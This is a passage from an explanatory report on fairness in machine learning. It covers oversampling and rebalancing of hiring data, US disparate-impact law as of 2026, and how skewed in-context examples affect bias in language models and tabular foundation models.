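Suppose that men and women have equal positive rates in the fair world, and that false labels occur at random within each group and true label. Every man with a doctorate has the positive label, so no deserving men lost theirs. No man with a bachelor's degree has it, so no undeserving men gained it. Therefore 45/63 of the men, or 71%, deserve the positive label. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have the positive label, so at most a third of deserving women lost theirs. At most (10/37) ÷ (2/3) of the women, or 41%, therefore deserve it. The two rates cannot be equal, so label bias alone cannot have produced these data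 from that fair world.

The second idea of fairness does fit, because the women's positive rate is two thirds of the men's at every degree level. We would see the same ratio if men and women with the same degree were equally deserving and a third of the deserving women had received a false negative label.

The test treats small samples as exact probabilities, and real records rarely include people whose outcome is certain. It also cannot rule out selection bias in a world with equal positive rates. Favier and colleagues prove that some pattern of missing people can explain any gap. A developer who suspects selection bias therefore needs evidence from outside the data, such as how the organisation collected its records and who never applied.

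## Oversampling as a remedy in hiring tests

An employer can also skew training data to help a disadvantaged group. If it passed few Black applicants in earlier hiring rounds, it can duplicate the records of those who passed, so that a classifier learns from data in which Black applicants pass more often. This is a form of oversampling. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, tested it on real job applications and knew of no earlier study of its effect on adverse impact.

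### The applicants and the models

The 2,501 people in the data applied for US jobs in a service industry that employs mostly women. They recorded answers to five interview questions and filled in a questionnaire with 16 scales for traits such as sociability and work ethic. Software transcribed the recordings. Applicants who passed the firm's screening have the positive label. The firm passed 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants. The Black pass rate is 0.77 times the white rate and the Hispanic pass rate is 0.62 times the white rate, both below four fifths.

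1. Split the applicants into three parts with nearly the same pass rates for each group.
2. In two of the parts, change the number of Black and Hispanic applicants who passed, until each group's pass rate is 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4 times the white rate.
3. Train a model on those two parts and score the applicants in the third, which stays unskewed.
4. Pass the highest-scoring half of the test applicants and compare the groups' pass rates.
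5. Repeat until each part has served once as the test set.

Only the 0.6 target required removing people who had passed. The other targets required a lot of copying. To equalize pass rates, each Black applicant who passed had to appear about 1.8 times on average, and each Hispanic applicant who passed about 2.6 times. For a ratio of 1.4, those averages rose to about 6 and 9.

Hickman and colleagues also varied whether the groups ended up equal in size and whether the added records were copies or synthetic. They trained 9,702 models in all, using 11 algorithms and 14 sets of features. No model received an applicant's race as an input.

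### A small gain for a small loss

An employer would probably use the most accurate model, so the next table gives the best one for each type of feature.

| Features | Pass rates in training data | Accuracy | Black-to-white ratio | Hispanic-to-white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Original | 60.2% | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| Questionnaire | Equal | 58.7% | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Transcripts | Original | 69.6% | 0.712 | 0.625 |
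| Transcripts | Equal | 69.7% | 0.742 | 0.647 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.715 | 0.611 |
| Both | Equal | 69.3% | 0.747 | 0.649 |

Equal pass rates in training raised every ratio, but none reached 0.8. Even a training ratio of 1.4 did not bring the best model with both types of feature to that level. Its pass rate for all non-white applicants, divided by its rate for white applicants, rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, and its accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points.

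Averages over all the models show the same pattern. Raising the training ratio from 0.6 to 1.4 increased the Black-to-white ratio by 0.16 for questionnaire models and by 0.07 for transcript models. Also making the groups equal in size usually added about 0.01. Using synthetic records instead of copies mattered even less, helping some models and hurting others.

Accuracy here means agreement with the firm's earlier screening decisions. Hickman and colleagues had no data on how people performed once hired, so the lost accuracy could lead to worse hires or could mean that the model repeats fewer of the firm's past mistakes. They also warn that 2,501 applicants is a small sample for this kind of software, and suspect that oversampling would have a smaller effect on more accurate models.

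### Why copying does so little

Suppose a developer copies records until each Black applicant who passed appears k times. If a model can see race, this multiplies every Black applicant's odds of passing by k, which lowers the group's cutoff on the true probability. A model that cannot see race has only the features x, and for an applicant with those features the odds become

original odds × [1 + (k − 1) × w(x)],

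where w(x) is the share of Black applicants among the people with those features who passed. If w(x) is the same for everyone, all the odds rise by the same factor. The applicants stay in the same order, and a firm that passes the top half passes exactly the same people. Copying changes the order only if some features are more common among successful Black applicants than among other successful applicants. The remedy therefore works through proxies, just as false labels do their harm through them.

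The earlier bell-curve example with the 65% score shows how much room there is to improve. The ratios below are for its skewed sample, before any copying, when the firm picks the top half.

| What the classifier sees | Women-to-men ratio, original training data | Ratio after copying promoted women until the rates match |
|---|---|---|
| Score and gender | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Score and a proxy that is right for 80% of people | 0.56 | 0.83 |
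| Score only | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Once the rates match, gender no longer helps to predict promotion, so all three classifiers rank people by score alone. The only remaining gap comes from the scores. With the 85% score, copying would raise the ratio only from 0.49 to 0.65 for a classifier that uses gender. The hiring results fit this pattern, since the best questionnaire model, which was the least accurate of the three, gained the most.

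The four-fifths rule is harder to meet when selection is more competitive. If the firm in the example picked only the top tenth by score, the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.69, with the same people and scores. For this reason, Hickman and colleagues also ran their tests at a 10% pass rate.

### Copies, synthetic records and discarded records

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new records between existing ones. Suppose a Black applicant who passed scored 60 for sociability and 70 for work ethic, and one of the most similar Black applicants who passed scored 70 and 90. SMOTE takes the differences, 10 and 20, multiplies both by the same random number between 0 and 1, and adds the results to the first applicant's scores. If the number is 0.3, the new record has scores of 63 and 76 and the label "passed".

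When oversampling copies existing records, every record describes a real person, but a flexible model can memorise a few people who each appear nine times. SMOTE reduces that risk by creating new records between existing ones instead of exact repeats. It relies on the assumption that anyone whose data fell between those of two successful applicants would also have succeeded. That is plausible for two questionnaire scores, but a point midway between two interview transcripts may not correspond to any answer a person could give.

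Discarding records avoids both problems but wastes data. To equalise the pass rates in the hiring data, a developer would have to drop the records of about 165 of the 382 Black applicants who failed and 183 of the 301 Hispanic applicants who failed. With unlimited data, copying records, discarding them or giving them different weights, as reweighing does, would all have the same effect on a group's odds.

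### Nine ways to rebalance a data set

Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid, in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, a later study from Dundalk Institute of Technology in Ireland, crossed three rules for group sizes with three rules for choosing records. They used ten public data sets from fields such as finance, health and education, not hiring tests. Applied to the white and Black applicants in the hiring data, their group-size rules would give roughly these numbers:

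| Rule | White: passed, failed | Black: passed, failed | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 549, 366 | 326, 382 | 60%, 46% |
| Equalised: same total, same pass rate | 493, 422 | 382, 326 | 54%, 54% |
| Focused: add only disadvantaged people with the positive label | 549, 366 | 573, 382 | 60%, 60% |
| Balanced: raise every cell to the size of the largest | 549, 549 | 549, 549 | 50%, 50% |

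The equalised rule discards records from two cells and adds records to the other two, using the same target sizes as reweighing. The other two rules only add records.

All nine methods create new records with a variant of SMOTE, but they differ in how they choose the existing records to build on. Uniform sampling picks existing records at random. Preferential sampling picks those closest to the decision boundary, which are the people whose predictions from a first classifier are least certain. Weighted preferential sampling picks at random but gives records near the boundary a higher chance of selection.

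Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues ran every method with 50 random seeds and five types of classifier. The next table gives their median results for logistic regression on Adult, with race as the protected attribute. The true positive gap is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the advantaged group's. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for people with the positive label and one for people with the negative label.

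| Group sizes | Records chosen | Ratio of predicted positive rates | True positive gap | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 0.41 | −0.13 | 82% | 68% |
| Equalised | Uniform | 0.73 | 0.02 | 82% | 68% |
| Equalised | Preferential | 1.21 | 0.19 | 82% | 68% |
| Equalised | Weighted | 2.46 | 0.33 | 80% | 61% |
| Focused | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.06 | 82% | 69% |
| Focused | Preferential | 0.83 | 0.07 | 82% | 69% |
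| Focused | Weighted | 0.88 | 0.08 | 82% | 69% |
| Balanced | Uniform | 0.79 | 0.02 | 77% | 76% |
| Balanced | Preferential | 0.76 | 0.01 | 77% | 76% |
| Balanced | Weighted | 2.23 | 0.40 | 80% | 70% |

Several methods nearly doubled the ratio without a visible loss of accuracy, a much larger gain than in the hiring study. Others raised it too far. The equalised weighted method moved it from 0.41 to 2.46, which is the inverse, so the gap was just as large but in the other direction. Records near the boundary have a strong effect because a small change there flips many predictions.

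The ratio overstates the balanced rule's improvement. The rule's uniform version raised the ratio from 0.41 to 0.79 but narrowed the difference in predicted positive rates only from 9 points to 8. These figures imply that the classifier went from favouring about 15% of white people and 6% of others to favouring about 38% and 30%. The ratio rose mainly because the classifier favoured far more people of every race. An employer with a fixed number of jobs can't do that, and much of the gain could disappear once it passes only the top scorers.

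Across all the data sets, different methods ranked first on different measures. Preferential sampling with equalised sizes ranked first on the ratio, in 9 of 15 combinations of data set and protected attribute, but only seventh on the average gap in error rates. Uniform sampling with equalised sizes ranked first on that gap, and the unaltered data gave the highest accuracy. The focused methods ranked second to fourth on both fairness measures, which makes them the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know which measure will matter.

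### What remains of the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars both intentional employment discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice, such as a test, disproportionately harms one group. In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have caused less disparity.

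The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and is not part of this statute. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not a legal theory of its own.

Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that federal enforcement has retreated since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 directed the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) goes further. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional as the EEOC applies them, because fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Under its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose,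 and any proposed alternative must work equally well. The opinion does not mention the four-fifths rule by name.

The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the guidelines, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Until a final rule takes effect, the four-fifths rule stays in the EEOC's regulations. In October the EEOC also withdrew its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records.

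None of this repeals the statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims (National Law Review), and some states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Withdrawing the guidelines would also take away an accepted way for employers to prove that a test is job-related. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. Burrows warns that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

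### Whether rebalancing counts as adjusting scores

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This appears to rule out several corrections from earlier sections, such as a separate cutoff for each group. Hickman and colleagues think it is probably also illegal to give a hiring model the applicant's race or to build a separate model for each group. Rebalancing the training data is attractive partly because it involves neither practice.

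The argument that oversampling is legal depends on timing. A developer rebalances old records before any new applicant takes the test, and the finished model then scores everyone by the same formula with the same cutoff, with no later changes to anyone's score. Hickman and colleagues rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a fire department promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters had done better on the exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable. Hickman and colleagues read the decision as allowing an employer to adjust a test for fairness while designing it, but not during or after its use. The third step of a disparate-impact case supports their argument, since employers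 are expected to consider alternatives that cause less disparity.

The legal case against oversampling is that the developer uses race to choose which records to copy, in order to change how many people of each race pass. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking step is intentional discrimination if the employer takes it to alter the racial balance. A court that accepted this could find oversampling illegal without deciding whether it adjusts anyone's score. The office's narrow view of disparate impact also weakens the employer's defence, because an employer that is less likely to lose a disparate-impact suit will find it harder to show a strong basis in evidence for acting to avoid one.

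An employer might instead defend rebalancing as a voluntary affirmative action plan. The Supreme Court allowed some such plans in 1979 and 1987. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on them in June 2026. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse the rulings, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have undermined them. Its opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

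The wording of the 1991 ban fits separate cutoffs much better than it fits a single model trained on rebalanced data, so a claim of intentional discrimination is probably the greater risk. That risk should grow as the target ratio rises. A developer who equalises pass rates in the training data can argue that the model no longer learns from a past disparity, but one who trains on a ratio of 1.4 has taught the model to count signs of minority membership in an applicant's favour.

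The hiring results also bear on the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. Rebalancing lowered the accuracy of the best model with both types of feature by 1.3 points, so an employer could call the rebalanced version less effective. The best transcript model was just as accurate after rebalancing, and its ratios rose by 0.02 to 0.03. A rejected applicant could point to that version as an alternative, although accuracy here means agreement with the firm's past decisions, which is weak evidence of how well the model would pick good employees.

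## Skewed examples in prompts to language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can classify people without being trained on their records. The user describes the task in a prompt, then adds a few labelled examples and the record of an unlabelled person, and the model supplies the missing label. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples act as a tiny training sample, but only for that prediction, because the model's weights don't change.

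An experimenter can choose every row of that sample and so set its group shares and positive rates exactly. This prompt has two men and two women with matching ages, education, jobs and hours:

```
Predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.
Answer yes or no.

Sex: male; age: 44; education: degree; job: sales; hours: 45. Answer: yes
Sex: male; age: 31; education: high school; job: repairs; hours: 40. Answer: yes
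Sex: female; age: 44; education: degree; job: sales; hours: 45. Answer: no
Sex: female; age: 31; education: high school; job: repairs; hours: 40. Answer: no
Sex: female; age: 38; education: some college; job: office; hours: 40. Answer:
```

Women make up half of the four rows, and the positive rate is 100% for men and 0% for women. Sex is the only feature that separates the labels, so a classifier trained from scratch on these rows could only learn to predict the label from sex. A language model also draws on the text it was trained on, which links pay to education and jobs and may contain stereotypes about men and women.

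Three runs on the same test people can separate the model's own bias from the bias that skewed examples add. The first run uses no examples and measures the gap between men and women that the model produces on its own. The second uses examples in which men and women have equal positive rates, and shows how adding examples without a skew changes that gap. The third uses skewed examples, and the difference between its gap and the second run's gap is the effect of the skew.

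### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 32 examples

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned rows of the Adult census data into sentences and asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to classify them. Each prompt had 32 examples, the most that would fit. In the examples, the positive rate for men was either equal to the rate for women or higher by 50 or 100 percentage points. Among the 200 people in the test set, men and women had equal positive rates. The figures for prompts without examples come from a separate experiment in the same paper, which also used test data with equal rates.

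| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5: demographic parity gap | GPT-3.5: equalized odds gap | GPT-4: demographic parity gap | GPT-4: equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 points | 20 points | 21 points | 26 points |
| Equal positive rates | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 points apart | 3 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| 100 points apart | 12 | 20 | 28 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that 32 skewed examples can strongly affect fairness. This holds for the most extreme skew, a 100-point difference between the sexes' positive rates, which added 18 points to GPT-4's demographic parity gap compared with equal-rate examples. A 50-point difference had almost no effect, although a smaller difference greatly widened the gap in the trained promotion networks. Even at 100 points, the models relied mostly on other information. A classifier trained only on those 32 examples could fit them perfectly by using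 sex alone, and its gap would then be 100 points.

Compared with prompts that had no examples, the most skewed examples gave GPT-3.5 a smaller demographic parity gap and GPT-4 a gap only 7 points larger. Much of the bias was therefore already in the models, and examples with equal rates across groups reduced it.

These figures are rough. If the test set had 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would typically move a single gap by 6 or 7 points. The example sets probably also differed in more than their skew. A skew towards men should not improve predictions when the men and women in the test set have equal positive rates, yet GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 61.5% with equal-rate examples to 70.5% with the most skewed ones, and GPT-4's rose from 72% to 79%.

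Equal-rate examples appear to help even more in the paper's second test, but part of that improvement almost certainly comes from a change of test set. GPT-4's demographic parity gap fell from 71 points with no examples to 38 with 16 examples and 30 with 32. The test data supposedly had a 50-point difference in positive rates, but the no-example figures almost certainly come from data in which every man and no woman had the positive label. With equal numbers of men and women, accuracy on such data must equal (1 + gap)/2. That gives 85.5% for GPT-4 and 73% for GPT-3.5, which are exactly the accuracies in the paper. The runs with examples do not fit the formula.

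### What a run without examples can miss

The gap between men and women without examples depends on the prompt as well as the model. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, also tested GPT-3.5 on Adult. Without examples, it predicted the positive label for 46% of men and 6.5% of women. This 40-point gap is more than twice the one in *DecodingTrust*. Different test data explain some of this, since the figures imply that about 30% of the men and 13% of the women had the positive label. But the true positive rates also differed by 48 points, compared with at most 20 in *DecodingTrust*, and sampling people at random within each combination of sex and label would not change those rates. The prompts used different wording and features, which may account for the rest.

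Deleting sex from the prompt reduced the gap in predicted positive rates from 40 points to 29, and the gap in true positive rates from 48 to 27. The remaining gaps may come from proxies for sex, such as the "husband" and "wife" entries in the Adult dataset.

A small gap between groups can also be misleading when the prompt contains no examples. On German credit records, GPT-3.5 rated 98% of both men and women as good risks. The gap was close to zero because the model gave nearly all applicants the same rating, and its accuracy was near 50%.

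In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested three small models from Google's Gemma family using prompts with zero, four or eight examples from the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets. They chose the examples either at random or in equal numbers from the four cells. In some tests, they also deleted the protected attribute or told the model to ignore it. The results varied so much with these choices that they consider such tests a limited guide to a model's own bias.

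### Flipping the labels in the examples

For each test person, Liu and colleagues next gave GPT-3.5 a set of 50 randomly chosen examples, first with correct labels and then with every label reversed. The earlier experiments on ordinary training data reversed only the disadvantaged group's positive labels. In the table, the gap is the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the other group's.

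| Data and disadvantaged group | Examples | True positive gap | Accuracy, disadvantaged group | Accuracy, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | None | −48 points | 90% | 74% |
| | 50 correct | −27 | 90% | 78% |
| | 50 flipped | +4 | 68% | 61% |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | None | −33 | 66% | 66% |
| | 50 correct | −21 | 63% | 64% |
| | 50 flipped | +8 | 48% | 41% |
| German credit, women | None | +3 | 47% | 56% |
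| | 50 correct | 0 | 61% | 61% |
| | 50 flipped | +17 | 61% | 56% |

Correct examples narrowed the gap in Adult and COMPAS, but it remained larger than the gap for a small neural network trained on the full data (12 points in Adult). Liu and colleagues attribute the remainder to bias from the model's original training. That is plausible, but random examples from Adult also carry that dataset's skew towards men. Examples with equal rates for men and women would have separated the two sources of bias better.

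Flipping the labels reverses the skew in the examples. If 31% of men and 11% of women start with the positive label, 69% and 89% have it afterwards. The examples then counteract the model's existing bias, and in Adult they nearly cancelled it. But flipping also reverses every useful pattern, such as the link between education and income. In COMPAS the model became less accurate than a coin toss, so its small gap has no practical value. Liu and colleagues write that flipping reduced bias in all three data sets, but in their figures for German credit the true positive gap grew from 0 to 17 points.

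### Choosing examples by group

The closest successor to the *DecodingTrust* test is by Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), who set the positive rate for each sex independently in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*. They used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on Adult, German credit and two tasks from the US census survey. For each test person, they picked the most similar people of the same sex as examples and labelled them with the model's own predictions, made without examples, so that the method would work without labelled data. They tried positive rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% for each sex, which makes 36 combinations. They do not report how many examples each prompt contained.

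Raising the positive rate in the women's prompts raised the women's predicted positive rate, eventually above the men's. With randomly chosen examples, the positive rate had no clear effect. Similarity may therefore partly explain why a moderate skew had so little effect in *DecodingTrust*, though the models and prompts also differed.

With the best combination, the ratio of the lower predicted positive rate to the higher one in Adult rose from 0.36 to 0.93 for Mistral 7B, while accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. For Mixtral, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 79% to 76%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Cherepanova and colleagues chose the combination using ratios measured on the test set. Making predicted positive rates more equal could also make error rates less equal. On the census income task, Mistral's ratio of predicted positive rates rose from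 0.86 to 0.99, but its equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

Because each woman's prompt contains only women, the model never receives examples of men and women with different labels in the same prompt. The examples only indicate whether positive answers are common or rare. The method therefore works much like a separate cutoff for each sex, and an employer who used it in a hiring test could face the same legal objection.

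Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight ways of choosing or relabelling the examples in prompts with eight conventional corrections for trained classifiers. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, on Adult, COMPAS and the records of 30,000 credit customers. In some prompts, half the examples came from the disadvantaged group and half of them had the positive label. Others used only disadvantaged people, with either half or all of them labelled positive. On average, the conventional methods scored 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and were 11% more accurate. Stronger language models did not reverse the result.

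Earlier studies had reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to those studies' test data, which often had equal numbers from all four cells. Switching to such a test set improved the language models' fairness scores by 36% to 138%. The main *DecodingTrust* experiment also used test data with equal positive rates, so the gaps it reports may be smaller than the same models would show on a representative sample of Adult.

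### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model also learns from examples at prediction time, but it takes columns of numbers and categories instead of sentences. Its developers train it once on many data sets. A user then supplies labelled rows from a new task, and the model predicts labels for other rows without changing its weights. TabPFNv2 accepts up to 10,000 examples and TabICL up to 500,000. Both learned from artificial data, whereas a third model, TabDPT, learned from real data.

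In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested all three on eight data sets. The table gives TabPFNv2's results, with up to 10,000 examples, for predicting which of 22,268 people in Alabama earned at least $50,000.

| How the examples were prepared | Accuracy | Gap in predicted positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
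| Random choice | 80.8% | 14.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 81.0% | 14.1 | 5.4 |
| Correlation with sex removed | 81.4% | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Only people whose sex is hard to predict | 80.1% | 8.9 | 3.3 |

Using equal numbers of men and women made almost no difference. This fits the earlier result that a group's share of the data does not change the cutoffs when a classifier can identify the group. But it is a weak test, because the data probably already contained similar numbers of men and women.

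Removing the features' correlation with sex nearly doubled the gap between men and women in predicted positive rates. The method shifts each feature by one amount for men and another for women, so that the group averages match. Suppose it lowers men's weekly hours by 1.8 and raises women's by 1.8. A man who works 40 hours then has a value of 38.2 and a woman 41.8, so you can tell each person's sex from the decimals. TabPFNv2 could identify sex with 77% accuracy before the change and 100% after. Changing only the examples, not the test rows, lowered the accuracy to 54% and made the predictions fairer.

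The most successful method chose examples with weak proxies for sex. A second model estimates the probability p that a person is a man, and Kenfack and colleagues keep the person as an example only if both p and 1 − p are at most a threshold τ. If τ is 0.9, they keep people with p between 0.1 and 0.9. They set τ on separate records so that the sexes the method treats as possible include the true one about 95% of the time. But with this method, when the task was to predict public health insurance, the gap in true positive rates grew from 5.1 to 7.8 points and accuracy fell by 3 points.

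These models need labelled examples to make any prediction, so running them without examples cannot isolate their existing bias. Comparing models trained on different kinds of data is a partial substitute. TabPFNv2 and TabICL learned from artificial data, which should contain no stereotypes about real men and women, so their fairness gaps probably come from the examples. TabDPT was trained on real data and could have absorbed bias from it, but Kenfack and colleagues did not find it consistently less fair than the other two.

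### Models these tests do not cover

Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models from 2023 and 2024 have been tested with separately controlled positive rates in men's and women's examples. None of the language-model experiments described here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Current models accept much longer prompts, so an experimenter could now use hundreds or thousands of examples instead of 32, and a moderate skew might have a larger effect. For tabular foundation models, Kenfack and colleagues varied the group share and the choice of examples but did not set the groups' positive rates.
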